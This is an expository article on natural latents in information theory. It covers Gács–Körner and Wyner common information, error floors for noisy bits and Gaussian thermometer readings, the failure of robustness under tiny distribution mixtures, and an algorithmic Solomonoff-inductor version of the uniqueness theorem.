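Another reader, working mainly with GPT-5.6, extended the result to any number of observables and checked that proof in Lean too. Their bounds cover weak redundancy, strong redundancy and everything in between, but the constant depends on the number of observables.

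It is still unclear why such a simple statement has been so hard to prove. A reader asked Lorell whether the right concepts are missing or whether the conjecture is unnatural, and he replied that he had no idea. He hopes a shorter proof will explain the difficulty, preferably one that shows how to construct Γ.

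## How small the two errors can be made together

Adding noise to the latent nearly halved the total error for the noisy bit, but some error remained. The uniqueness bounds are useful only if we can make the errors small compared with the information that the observables share. For most pairs of observables, no latent can bring both the mediation and redundancy errors below a certain level. Two measures of common information from the 1970s help explain this limit, because each sets one kind of error to zero.

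### Two measures of common information

The Gács–Körner common information, the entropy of the block label, is the most that both sides can compute with certainty. Wyner common information, which Aaron Wyner introduced in 1975, is the least information about the data that an exact mediator must carry:

min I(Λ;X1,X2) over all latents with I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0.

*Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022), a monograph on both quantities, explains Wyner's through a simulation task. One computer has to produce X1 and another, in a separate room, has to produce X2, with the right joint distribution. Each can generate as much private randomness as it needs, but any dependence between the outputs has to come from random bits that both receive. Wyner's quantity is the number of shared bits they need per draw, averaged over many draws.

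For the noisy bit, both computers can receive the same fair coin toss W, and each can independently flip its copy with a small probability a before outputting it. Their outputs disagree when exactly one of them flips, so we choose a to satisfy 2a(1−a) = p. For p = 0.1, a is about 0.053. W has one bit of entropy, but the flips make the outputs noisy, so W carries only 0.873 bits of information about them, which is the minimum given earlier for an exact mediator.

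Mutual information always lies between the two measures. If Q is the block label, then I(X1;X2) = H(Q) + I(X1;X2|Q), so the Gács–Körner value H(Q) cannot exceed the mutual information. If Λ is an exact mediator, anything X1 tells us about X2 must also be in Λ, so

I(X1;X2) ≤ I(Λ;X2) ≤ I(Λ;X1,X2).

Here are the three quantities for some pairs, in bits:

| Pair | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
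|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-value example | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Original table of blocks | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Noisy bit, p = 0.1 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |
| Fair bit, erased half the time | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the last row, X1 is a fair coin and X2 is either a copy of it or a blank, with equal probability. The blank is compatible with both values of X1, so the joint probability table forms a single block. X1 and X2 share half a bit of information on average, but an exact mediator has to carry a full bit.

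An exact natural latent makes all three quantities equal, because it is both the block label and a mediator. The converse also holds. If the Gács–Körner value equals the mutual information, then I(X1;X2|Q) = 0, so the block label mediates. If the Wyner value equals the mutual information, the sum rule below implies that the simplest mediator has no stochastic redundancy error. That mediator is then an exact stochastic natural latent, which guarantees that an exact deterministic one exists. When the observables are independent, all three quantities are zero and the natural latent is a constant. An exact natural latent that contains any information therefore requires all three to be equal and positive.

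Both measures also arise in a communication problem called the Gray–Wyner network. A sender who sees both observables broadcasts one message to two receivers and sends each a private message, so that the first can reconstruct X1 and the second can reconstruct X2. Wyner's quantity is the smallest broadcast that works if the three messages together contain only H(X1,X2) bits, the minimum for describing the pair. The Gács–Körner quantity is the largest broadcast that works if neither receiver gets more bits than its own observable requires. *Extended Gray–Wyner System with Complementary Causal Side Information* (Li and El Gamal, 2017) lists both among the extreme points of the set of message sizes that work.

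The errors of a natural latent measure the waste in this network. Suppose the broadcast carries the information in Λ about the data, and the private messages supply the rest. The first receiver then gets I(Λ;X2|X1) more bits than it needs to reconstruct X1, and the second gets I(Λ;X1|X2) more than it needs to reconstruct X2. The three messages together use I(X1;X2|Λ) more bits than are needed to describe the pair. *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling* (Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran, 2012) studies the same three errors and calls the set of achievable combinations the "region of tension".

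### What one per cent of noise does

Suppose X1 and X2 are copies of the same fair bit, except that 1% of the time a fresh random bit replaces the second copy. Half of these replacements happen to match the original, so this is the noisy bit with p = 0.005. The table below gives the three quantities for different replacement rates, in bits:

| Replacement rate | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
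|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.714 | 0.942 |

At a rate of 1%, the Gács–Körner value falls from 1 bit to 0, while the mutual information falls by less than 5%. As in the altered table of blocks, a small probability in the empty cells is enough to join the blocks.

Gács and Körner proved in 1973 that collecting more draws and allowing a small chance of disagreement doesn't recover the lost bit. *A short proof of the Gács–Körner theorem* gives a shorter argument. Suppose Alice sees a million independent draws of X1, Bob sees the corresponding draws of X2, and each wants to compute one fair bit that matches the other's. With a replacement rate of 1%, no function of Alice's draws has a correlation above 0.99 with any function of Bob's, however many draws they collect. Their bits can therefore agree at most 99.5% of the time, which Alice and Bob can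 already achieve by each reporting their first draw.

More flips of Carol's coin were useful because every flip depended on the same bias. Here each draw has its own bit, so later draws give no information about earlier ones.

The errors change gradually, even though the Gács–Körner value jumps. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) contrasts that jump with Wyner's quantity, which is a continuous function of the distribution. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran prove a similar result for all three errors of a latent. If P changes by moving a total probability of t, each achievable error rises by at most 2h(t) + t log2 m, where m is the number of values of the larger observable. For the 1% replacement rate, t is 0.005, so the bound guarantees a latent with no error above 0.096 bits. A copy of X1 does better, since its only error is 0.045 bits.

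They also show that when the observables have finitely many values, the set of achievable errors includes its boundary, so the two errors can approach zero together only if some latent makes both exactly zero. Every finite pair without an exact natural latent therefore has a positive minimum error, though it may be very small.

Exact natural latents also arise in a cryptographic task where two people want to draw a correlated pair of values, one each, without either learning more about the other's value than their own value reveals. Both follow the agreed steps honestly but may remember everything they see. If they start with no correlated data, they can do this only if the pair has an exact natural latent. When it does, one person draws the latent and sends it to the other, and each then privately draws their own value from its distribution given the latent. The message reveals nothing extra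 because each person's value already determines the latent.

Exact common parts can still be useful if the data contain them by construction. In *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues trained a neural network on pairs of computer-generated images. In one dataset, both images in a pair showed an object of the same shape and size from the same angle, but the colours of the object, floor and wall varied independently. The part of the network's output meant for common information contained about 8.5 of the 8.9 bits that specify the shape, size and angle, and almost no information about the colours. Training favoured giving both images in a pair the same distribution over this part of the output, which is a soft version of exact stochastic redundancy.

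### The sum rule

For any latent and any pair of observables, the redundancy errors obey

I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) = I(Λ;X1,X2) − I(X1;X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ).

The total redundancy error equals the information the latent carries about the observables, minus the information the observables share, plus the dependence between them that the latent leaves unexplained. The formula used earlier to find how much two candidates have in common is the special case where the latent is a function of the data, so that I(Λ;X1,X2) = H(Λ).

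The proof applies the chain rule to each redundancy error. First, the information in both observables about Λ is the information in X2 plus whatever X1 adds:

I(Λ;X1|X2) = I(Λ;X1,X2) − I(Λ;X2).

Next, expand the information that X1 and Λ together give about X2, once with X1 first and once with Λ first:

I(X1;X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) = I(Λ;X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ).

Solving this for I(Λ;X2|X1) and adding the result to the first equation cancels the I(Λ;X2) terms and leaves the sum rule. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran used the same identity in 2012. A July 2026 LessWrong post on Gaussian latents derived it for natural latents and used it to work out how small the errors can be.

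Once we fix the mediation error, the only term on the right that depends on the latent is I(Λ;X1,X2). The latent with the lowest total redundancy error is therefore the one that carries the least information about the data. For exact mediators, the minimum of I(Λ;X1,X2) is the Wyner common information, so the total redundancy error is at least the Wyner common information minus the mutual information between X1 and X2.

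For the noisy bit with p = 0.1, the minimum total error is 0.873 − 0.531 = 0.342 bits. The coin toss W reaches this minimum, with an error of 0.171 bits for each observable, while a copy of X1 has a total error of 0.469 bits. For the bit that is erased half the time, the minimum is 0.5 bits, and a copy of X1 reaches it.

If we allow some mediation error, we need to find the least information a latent can carry while leaving at most that much dependence unexplained. Wyner also proposed this relaxed problem. It usually has no simple solution, but it does for Gaussian variables.

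### Two thermometers

Suppose two thermometers measure the same temperature T, and each adds its own independent error. If T and both errors follow bell curves, the readings X1 and X2 are jointly Gaussian. One number, the correlation ρ, then completely describes their dependence. We take ρ to lie between 0 and 1. If T has a standard deviation of 3 degrees and each error has a standard deviation of 1 degree, then ρ = 9/(9+1) = 0.9.

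Changing the units doesn't affect any of the information quantities, so we can rescale everything to have mean 0 and variance 1:

X1 = √ρ T + √(1−ρ) N1
X2 = √ρ T + √(1−ρ) N2

N1 and N2 are the rescaled errors. For such a pair of readings, *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* gives a Gács–Körner value of zero and a Wyner value of ½log2((1+ρ)/(1−ρ)). Their mutual information is ½log2(1/(1−ρ²)). At ρ = 0.9, the mutual information is 1.198 bits, but an exact mediator must carry at least 2.124 bits about the readings. The true temperature T is an exact mediator that attains this minimum.

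By the sum rule, the lowest total redundancy error for an exact mediator is the difference between the last two formulas:

½log2((1+ρ)/(1−ρ)) − ½log2(1/((1−ρ)(1+ρ))) = log2(1+ρ).

The temperature has the same error for each thermometer, so each error is ½log2(1+ρ), or 0.463 bits at ρ = 0.9. No exact mediator can have both errors below this. As the thermometers become more accurate and ρ approaches 1, the error grows towards half a bit.

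Better thermometers make the error larger because the second reading then adds more information about T. After one reading, the variance of T is 1−ρ, and after both it is (1−ρ)/(1+ρ). The second reading divides the variance by 1+ρ, which provides ½log2(1+ρ) bits of information because T is Gaussian. When the thermometers are very accurate, each reading provides far more information about T than we had initially, so a second reading nearly halves the variance, however small it already is, and provides nearly half a bit.

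Much the same is true of the bias of Carol's coin. A second batch of flips doubles the evidence about the bias, which adds about half a bit of information. Larger batches give a more precise estimate of the bias but don't reduce this error.

If ρ is exactly 1, the readings are identical, and a copy of either one has no error. The error of the best exact mediator therefore approaches half a bit as ρ approaches 1, but is zero when ρ equals 1.

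The error is smaller for weakly correlated readings, but it exceeds the information they share whenever ρ is below about 0.618. At ρ = 0.3, for example, the readings share 0.068 bits, while the best exact mediator has an error of 0.189 bits for each reading.

### Trading one error for the other

We can lower the redundancy errors by leaving some dependence unexplained. To describe the trade, choose r between 0 and ρ so that the mediation error equals the mutual information of a Gaussian pair with correlation r:

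I(X1;X2|Λ) = ½log2(1/(1−r²)).

At r = 0 the latent explains all the dependence, and at r = ρ it explains none. Sula and Gastpar (2019), in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case*, prove that a latent with this mediation error must carry at least

½log2( (1+ρ)(1−r) / ((1−ρ)(1+r)) )

bits of information about the data. Their formula uses natural logarithms and writes √(1−e^(−2γ)) where we have r, with γ as the mediation error, but it is otherwise the same.

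Now we put this minimum into the sum rule, subtract the mutual information of the readings, and add the mediation error. Since 1−ρ² = (1−ρ)(1+ρ), and likewise for r, the total redundancy error is at least

½log2( (1+ρ)(1−r)/((1−ρ)(1+r)) × (1−ρ)(1+ρ) × 1/((1−r)(1+r)) )
= log2((1+ρ)/(1+r)).

The larger of the two redundancy errors is at least half of this:

larger redundancy error ≥ ½log2((1+ρ)/(1+r)).

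This agrees with the July post's result. The post appeared on a forum and was not peer-reviewed, but the derivation uses only the sum rule and Sula and Gastpar's published theorem.

The hard part of proving that theorem is ruling out every other latent, including non-Gaussian ones. Sula and Gastpar replace the limit on the mediation error with a penalty for exceeding it, which can only lower the minimum. They then use a theorem about entropies to show that Gaussian variables minimise the penalised problem, which leaves a calculation with variances and correlations. With a penalty weight of 1/r, the resulting lower bound matches what an explicit Gaussian latent achieves. For exact mediators, a cruder use of the same entropy theorem gives a lower bound of I(X1;X2)/ρ. At ρ = 0.9, this bound is only 1.33 bits, while the true minimum is 2.12 bits.

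In the thermometer example, the latents that reach the limit are the true temperature T plus independent Gaussian noise. The noise hides the finest detail in T, which is the part that a second thermometer helps most to determine. It also leaves the readings slightly correlated given the latent, since both still depend on the hidden detail. Adding more noise raises r, and at r = ρ the latent contains no information about T.

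Some of these latents for ρ = 0.9, with all quantities except r in bits, are:

| r | Information about the data | Mediation error | Redundancy error, for each reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.124 | 0 | 0.463 |
| 0.3 | 1.677 | 0.068 | 0.274 |
| 0.474 | 1.381 | 0.183 | 0.183 |
| 0.7 | 0.873 | 0.486 | 0.080 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.198 | 0 |

The first small amount of blur helps most. Going from r = 0 to r = 0.3 leaves less than 6% of the dependence unexplained but lowers the redundancy error by 41%. The latent in the last row is uninformative, equivalent to a constant. If we start there and add a little information about the temperature, the explained dependence grows about 18 times as fast as the redundancy error for each reading. In general this ratio is 2ρ/(1−ρ), so it rises steeply as the thermometers improve.

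As r increases, the mediation error rises and the lowest possible redundancy error falls. The largest of the three errors is therefore smallest when they are all equal. Setting the two formulas equal gives

1/((1−r)(1+r)) = (1+ρ)/(1+r),

so 1−r = 1/(1+ρ), or r = ρ/(1+ρ). Substituting this into either formula gives the best balanced error:

½log2((1+ρ)²/(1+2ρ)).

At ρ = 0.9, the formula gives the 0.183 bits in the middle row. As ρ approaches 1, its value approaches ½log2(4/3), or about 0.21 bits. For any Gaussian pair with ρ below 1, every latent has at least one error no smaller than the formula's value, so no approximate natural latent exists at a lower tolerance.

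### Uniqueness near the floor

Since ε can't be smaller than the best balanced error, the uniqueness theorem's earlier bound of 3ε bits for stochastic latents with independent noise can't be smaller than three times that error.

The table below compares the guarantee with an actual gap, when Alice and Bob each draw their own value from the distribution of the best balanced latent given both readings. The last column gives the information about the data that Bob's value contains and Alice's lacks. Everything except ρ is in bits.

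| ρ | Shared by the readings | Best balanced error | Guaranteed maximum gap | Gap between Alice and Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.208 | 0.085 | 0.255 | 0.208 |
| 0.9 | 1.198 | 0.183 | 0.550 | 0.445 |
| 0.99 | 2.826 | 0.205 | 0.615 | 0.495 |
| 0.9999 | 6.144 | 0.207 | 0.622 | 0.500 |

The gap remains as the readings become nearly identical, even though Alice and Bob use the same rule. Each value is like a noisy measurement of the temperature indicated by the two readings. Bob's value is a second measurement about as precise as Alice's, so combining it with hers nearly halves the variance and adds about half a bit of information.

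As ρ approaches 1, the information the readings share grows without limit, so the gap matters less relative to it. The gap is guaranteed to be at most 46% of the shared information at ρ = 0.9 and about 10% at ρ = 0.9999. At ρ = 0.5, the bound is larger than all the information the readings share, so it is of little use.

As ρ increases, the gap also concerns smaller and smaller differences in temperature. If T has a standard deviation of 3 degrees and we express Alice's and Bob's values on the same scale, they typically differ by about 1.6 degrees at ρ = 0.9 and by about 0.05 degrees at ρ = 0.9999. For most purposes, the two values at ρ = 0.9999 would count as the same temperature, although the gap in bits is slightly larger than at ρ = 0.9.

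All the redundancy errors here are stochastic. Deterministic errors are never smaller, so the floor applies to deterministic latents too. The blurred temperature can't reach the floor under the deterministic conditions, because neither reading determines the infinitely many digits of its value, which makes its deterministic errors infinite. A deterministic latent for the thermometers would have to be a rounded quantity, and we can't use the Gaussian formula to work out how close such a latent can come to the floor.

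### When the observables are not Gaussian

Real data are rarely exactly Gaussian, so it matters whether a small departure removes the lower bound. In *Lower bound on Wyner's Common Information*, Sula and Gastpar (2021) extend their result to other continuous pairs. They prove that the least information a latent must carry is at most D bits lower than for a Gaussian pair with the same variances and correlation, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the pair's true distribution to that Gaussian.

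To turn this into a limit on the errors, we also have to allow for a change in the mutual information, which can exceed the Gaussian value by at most D. The sum rule then gives

larger redundancy error ≥ ½log2((1+ρ)/(1+r)) − D.

If D is 0.01 bits, the limit falls by at most 0.01 bits. For distributions far from Gaussian, the formula can become negative, in which case it gives no useful limit.

For one family of pairs, the lower bound on Wyner's quantity is exact even when D is large. Suppose the thermometer errors are still Gaussian, but the temperature is the sum of a Gaussian part and an independent part with any distribution. The second part could, for example, take one value by day and another by night. The true temperature is still the simplest exact mediator. Its redundancy errors again approach half a bit as the thermometers become more accurate, because a second reading still halves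 the remaining variance in the temperature.

For the noisy bit, by contrast, the gap between the Wyner common information and the mutual information vanishes as the noise does. The gap is 0.342 bits at p = 0.1, 0.070 bits at p = 0.01, and 0.040 bits at p = 0.005. One nearly reliable reading almost determines the value of a bit, so a second adds little, whereas a second reading of a continuous temperature can always improve the estimate of its finer digits.

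Finite observables without an exact natural latent have an error floor set by the amount of noise, though it can be negligible. Independent noise in each observable need not create a floor. In the image dataset, for example, the colours varied independently while the shape, size and angle remained an exact common part. The July post suggests that every shared concept in a noisy world has such a floor, which is too broad.

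Rounding the readings can also make smaller errors possible. Suppose the temperature varies over many degrees and the difference between two thermometer readings has a standard deviation of 0.01 degrees. For the unrounded readings, every latent has an error of at least about 0.21 bits. If each thermometer displays only whole degrees, the two displays disagree about 0.8% of the time, and a copy of one display is an exact mediator whose only error is about 0.075 bits. Rounding removes the finer digits from the data, so a latent for the displays doesn't have to account for the dependence between them. The same whole-degree value, used as a latent for the unrounded readings, would leave most of that dependence unexplained.

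## When two observers' predictions differ slightly

All the bounds so far assume that Alice and Bob have exactly the same distribution over the observables. Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper allows for errors only in mediation and redundancy, and the approximate results in *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* relax the same two conditions.

The uniqueness bound adds three errors, all averaged under one distribution, so we need a separate argument when the predictions differ. Suppose Alice predicts the data with P and Bob with Q. Alice calculates her latent's redundancy errors under P, and Bob calculates his latent's mediation error under Q. We can't add these errors without first knowing Bob's mediation error under P. It could be far larger than under Q, because P may give a lot of weight to cases that Q treats as almost impossible.

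### A channel that may or may not work

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows how badly this can go. Someone sends a string X1 of a million random bits into a channel, and a string X2 of a million bits comes out. There are two simple distributions for what happens:

- Under P0, the channel works perfectly, so X2 = X1. The string itself is an exact natural latent.
- Under Q0, the channel is broken, and X2 is random and independent of X1. A constant is an exact natural latent.

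Alice is almost sure that the channel works and Bob is almost sure that it is broken, but each gives the other's view a probability of δ = 2^(−50):

P = (1−δ) P0 + δ Q0
Q = δ P0 + (1−δ) Q0

In a typical draw from P, the strings match. Alice gives each matching pair a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). Bob gives it about 2^(−50) × 2^(−1,000,000), because nearly all of his probability of a match comes from the case where the channel works. The ratio is about 2^50, so the Kullback-Leibler divergence from P to Q, D(P‖Q), is about 50 bits. In a typical draw from Q, the strings don't match. Bob gives each such pair a probability of about 2^(−2,000,000), and Alice gives it about 2^(−50) times as much, so D(Q‖P) is also about 50 bits.

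Alice can use a copy of X1 as her latent, and Bob can use a constant. The table gives each latent's largest error, in bits, under both distributions. It also includes the match latent from the example of the two faulty machines. This latent is the string if X1 and X2 match and "nothing" if they don't.

| Latent | Largest error under Alice's P | Largest error under Bob's Q |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of X1 | 8.9 × 10^(−10) | about 1,000,000 |
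| A constant | about 1,000,000 | 8.9 × 10^(−10) |
| The match latent | 4.6 × 10^(−14) | 4.6 × 10^(−14) |

Alice's and Bob's latents each have an error of about 2^(−30) bits under their owner's distribution, but Alice's contains a million bits of information about the data and Bob's contains none.

This doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorem, since each latent fails completely under the other observer's distribution. (In the faulty machines example, everyone had the same distribution and would have accepted both candidates.) Bob's constant fails under Alice's distribution because it leaves a million bits unexplained whenever the channel works. Bob gives that case probability 2^(−50), but Alice considers it almost certain, so the error is about 2^50 times larger under her distribution.

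### The general form

Now let the strings have N bits and let each observer give the other's view a probability of δ. When δ is small:

- each latent has an error of about Nδ bits under its owner's distribution;
- the divergence between the observers is about log2(1/δ) bits in either direction;
- the latents differ by N bits.

(The post writes δ as 2^(−M) and at one point gives the divergence as about 2^(−M) too. That must be a slip, because its own calculation gives M.)

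Making the strings longer increases the difference without affecting the divergence, and we can keep the errors small by reducing δ. For instance, δ = 1/N² gives:

| N | Errors, in bits | Divergence, in bits | Difference between the latents, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 0.001 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 0.000001 | 40 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | about 0.000000001 | 60 | 1,000,000,000 |

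The errors shrink towards zero while the difference grows exponentially with the divergence. Wentworth and Lorell had hoped for a theorem that if two observers' distributions are within ε of each other in Kullback-Leibler divergence, their natural latents contain the same information about the data to within a fixed multiple of ε. The example rules this out, since no fixed multiple works for every row of the table.

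### Is this a flaw?

One reader of the post doubted that the behaviour was undesirable, and gave the example of two competing theories for predicting the neural activity in a human brain. Suppose a paper reports an experiment that decisively favours one of them. The result takes very few bits to state compared with the complexity of a brain, but researchers who read it might come to divide the brain into quite different parts.

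The same reader argued that the size of an update has no fixed relation to the size of the system it concerns. A researcher could change their mind after replicating the experiment from raw data, reading the paper, or skimming the abstract and recognising the names on it. These methods involve very different numbers of bits but could change the researcher's view in the same way. Another reader expected something like phase changes, where a small push moves a system into a different state, but would have been more comfortable if such points were rare.

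Others considered the purpose of natural latents. We would expect two observers who learn from mostly similar data to develop similar concepts, which would let us translate between people and machine learning models. On this view, the example shows that one way of making that expectation precise has failed. As one reader put it, both observers can point to the observables, which are out in the world, but each observer's distribution is internal and may be too complicated to compare. It would be convenient if sharing the observables were enough to determine the latent, but the example shows that it isn't, even for observers whose predictions are close in Kullback-Leibler divergence.

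The reply was that Alice and Bob have extremely different views of the world, and that slightly different training data probably wouldn't produce such a difference. This seems right about the original example, in which Alice expects the two strings to match and Bob expects them not to. If the state of the channel is permanent, they would almost completely agree after looking at both strings once.

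But the hoped-for theorem also fails when the divergence is tiny. Suppose each transmission separately either works or fails. Alice thinks it works with probability 2^(−50), and Bob thinks it works with probability 1/1,024. The divergence is now 0.038 bits from Bob's distribution to Alice's and 0.0014 bits in the other direction. Alice can use a constant as her latent, with an error of 8.9 × 10^(−10) bits under her distribution. Bob can use the match latent, whose largest error is 0.011 bits under his. Under Bob's distribution, his latent contains about 977 bits on average, while Alice's contains none.

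Shared data would help here too, though more slowly. If Alice is right, each failed transmission gives 0.0014 bits of evidence for her view, so about 7,000 failures are needed to reach odds of 1,000 to 1. If Bob is right, the first success gives 40 bits for his. After n failures in a row, success rates well below 1/n all remain plausible, so two observers who have seen the same n transmissions can still reasonably differ by about N/n bits on average. With million-bit strings, a thousand shared observations could leave a gap of roughly 1,000 bits, and a billion would leave about 0.001 bits. Similar data can therefore determine a concept on average, but a great deal may be needed if the concept matters only in rare cases that involve a lot of information.

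A further objection was that a sensible observer would use a separate latent for each hypothesis rather than look for a single latent over the whole mixture. People with two incompatible hypotheses usually keep separate concepts for each and try to find out which is true. Alice and Bob could do the same, with the string as the latent if the channel works and a constant if it doesn't. They would then agree on both latents and disagree only about which one applies. The match latent has much the same effect. This works well here because anyone who sees both strings can tell which case they are in, but two hypotheses about a brain may be much harder to tell apart.

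### Changing the distance

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* lists three possible responses, and the first is to measure the disagreement differently. Intuitively, P and Q are very different, so perhaps they shouldn't count as close under a good measure. Wentworth and Lorell were reluctant to give up the Kullback-Leibler divergence because they hoped to connect natural latents to thermodynamics and wanted bounds in terms of information. One reader suggested a distance that takes interventions into account. If the purpose of concepts is to help people control the world, two distributions should count as close when they lead to similar actions.

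A simpler distance is enough for a usable theorem. Let t be the total probability we must move to turn P into Q. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran's result about moving probability then limits how much the errors can change. We can split each distribution into a shared part, with probability 1−t, and a remainder, with probability t. Within the remainder, a latent's mediation error is between 0 and log2 m, where m is the number of values of the larger observable. Knowing which part a draw came from changes the error by at most h(t) under each distribution. Bob's mediation error under P is therefore at most 2h(t) + t log2 m larger than under Q.

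If all the errors are at most ε under each owner's distribution, the uniqueness theorem under P now gives

H(Alice's latent | Bob's latent) ≤ 3ε + 2h(t) + t log2 m.

The same bound holds with the roles swapped if we calculate the entropy under Q. Suppose two engineers use instruments that each record 500 bits, and their predictions differ by a total probability of 0.0001. The disagreement then adds only about 0.053 bits to the bound.

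The bound correctly gives no useful guarantee for the original channel, where t is almost 1. When Alice and Bob differ only over whether transmissions work one time in 1,024, t is only about 0.001, but t log2 m is about 977 bits. That is almost exactly the gap between their latents, so the theorem needs a term that grows with the size of the observables.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence can also be too pessimistic. Suppose Alice believes that the copy is perfect and Bob believes that it contains 1% noise. The divergence from Bob's distribution to Alice's is infinite, because she gives zero probability to a mismatch that he thinks possible. Yet both can use a copy of X1, which has no error under her distribution and only 0.045 bits under his. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* describes the collapse of the Gács–Körner common information under 1% noise as "essentially the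 tiny-mixtures problem". In both cases, a little extra probability in the wrong place has a drastic effect, but approximation solves the problem only for the noisy copy and not for the channel.

### Latents that survive an update

The second response is to impose stronger conditions on the latents. One draw can provide 50 bits of evidence, enough to change Bob's view of the channel to Alice's, so a latent that is natural under the current definition may no longer be natural after even a fairly small update.

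The same worry came up when a reader of the 2025 paper suggested that if two observers start with the same predictions, their latents will remain linked as the observers learn more. This is true in the exact case, because a relationship that holds with probability 1 still holds after we learn anything that had a positive probability. A co-author replied that they expected such updates to cause problems in the approximate case. A gap that is tiny on average can be huge in a rare case, and learning something that had probability 2^-50 can multiply the average gap by 2^50.

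We could therefore require a latent to stay natural after such updates. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, from August 2024, proves a related theorem. If a latent is approximately natural for a mixture of several distributions, and stays so when we change the mixture's weights, then it is approximately natural for each distribution separately.

The post illustrates this with a weighted average of several models of share prices. If a variable for "market conditions" is natural for the average and remains natural under other weights, every model must take market conditions into account. This condition would fail if one of the models returned random prices.

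For the channel, Alice's copy of X1 and Bob's constant both fail this test, because each has a very large error for some weights. If the channel works with probability w, the match latent's redundancy error is about h(w) for each observable. This is at most one bit for any w, and it is close to zero when w is close to 0 or 1, as in Alice's and Bob's distributions.

If both observers accept only latents that pass the test for mixtures of P and Q, all their candidates are approximately natural under both distributions, so the uniqueness theorem applies under each distribution. But to run the test, Alice needs to know roughly which distributions Bob might have. Latents made by resampling the data also help in the channel example, and they don't require this knowledge.

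### One true distribution

The third response is to define everything by a single distribution that describes how the environment really behaves. Both observers would look for latents that, as far as they can tell, are natural under that distribution. Wentworth and Lorell expected the result to resemble the work of Karl Friston, a neuroscientist who models living things as systems that try to predict their surroundings.

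The uniqueness theorem would apply unchanged, since its errors can be calculated under the true distribution. The difficulty would be with the phrase "as far as they can tell", because observers can misjudge those errors. If the channel really works, Bob's constant has a true error of a million bits, although he believes its error is less than a billionth of a bit. We would need some assurance that the observers' estimates of the errors are about right, and those estimates are hardest to check for rare events with large effects.

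### Replacing probabilities with programs

In September 2025, a reader of the paper pointed out that a theorem for approximate agreement would be powerful, because it would mean that if a superintelligence predicted some part of the world only slightly better than people do, its concepts for that part would have to map onto human ones. A coauthor replied that the existing theorems aren't always robust to disagreement about the observables, but that a "Solomonoff version" is.

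That version appears in *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, where a customer and a bartender are both Solomonoff inductors. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised predictor that considers every program that could have produced its data and gives more weight to shorter ones. The customer points to another patron's unfamiliar drink, asks for one of those, and receives what he expected. The puzzle is how the customer and bartender agreed on what counts as the same drink without first comparing thousands of labelled examples.

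The theorem is about particular strings x1, ..., xn, such as complete descriptions of individual drinks, so it needs no probability distribution. It replaces entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, where K(A|B) is the length of the shortest program that produces A from B. The two conditions become conditions on compression:

- **Mediation:** Λ and the extra strings φ1, ..., φn, taken all together, are within ε bits of the shortest way to produce all the data, with each xi computed from Λ and φi.
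- **Redundancy:** for each i separately, Λ' and an extra string φ'i are within ε' bits of the shortest way to produce xi.

Under mediation, anything relevant to more than one string has to be in Λ, because writing it out in several of the φi would waste space. Under redundancy, Λ' can contain only information that is in every string, because anything else would be wasted in the description of some xi. The conclusion is that

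K(Λ'|Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε' + log K(x)),

where O(...) means "at most a constant multiple of" and x is all the data together. If both latents meet both conditions, a short program can compute each from the other.

The proof follows the earlier diagrammatic proof. The error of a diagram is now the total length of the separate descriptions it implies, minus the length of the shortest joint description. Redundancy provides a short program that computes Λ' from each xi, and the Dangly Bit Lemma attaches copies of Λ' to two of the strings. Most steps add an error proportional to the logarithm of K(x), partly because programs sometimes have to include the lengths of their inputs. For two million bits of data, the logarithm is only about 21, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies it.

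A reviewer liked the result but noted that the post contains no rigorous examples or existence proofs. A simple candidate for an example is a pair of strings that begin with the same long random string C and end with different random strings, A and B. The shortest description of the pair should be about as long as C, A and B together, and the shortest description of each string should be about as long as C and its own ending together. C would then meet both conditions.

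To handle several kinds of drink, the inductors sort the strings into groups. Each group must have a natural latent that isn't empty, and strings in different groups must share no information. Among eight drinks, for example, the first, second, fifth and seventh might form one group, and the other four might form two pairs. If a grouping fully meets these conditions, it is unique, because two strings belong in the same group exactly when they share information. The post leaves open what happens to the grouping when strings in different groups share a little information.

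### Does the algorithmic version solve the problem?

The theorem assumes that both inductors run their programs on the same Turing machine, an idealised computer. A footnote relaxes this assumption by adding to the errors the number of bits needed to simulate one machine on the other. This lets the theorem tolerate a difference in expectations, since data with a short description on one machine may need a longer one on the other.

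In the channel example, Alice and Bob expect very different things before they see any data. Suppose they then see the same pair of strings, and the two strings match. Alice needs about a million bits to describe the pair. Bob needs about 50 more to say that the channel worked after all, but this is still far shorter than describing the two strings separately. Both therefore put the common string in their latent. If the strings don't match, both need about two million bits and leave the latent empty. In either case, their disagreement makes a difference of at most about 50 bits, instead of a million. This would guarantee nothing for a concept that contains fewer than 50 bits.

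Another reader of the 2025 paper didn't see how this got around the problem. The reader objected that both observers in the algorithmic version definitely see the same data, even if they can bring in different background knowledge with some extra bits. The bar post concedes much of this, saying that its "most egregious simplification" is to assume that both inductors observe all the drinks and already divide the world into the same individual drinks.

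Both sides have a point, because "agreement on the observables" can mean two things. The algorithmic theorem lets observers disagree about what data to expect, but requires that they have seen the same data. The probabilistic theorem requires them to have the same expectations, but can also apply to data that neither has seen.

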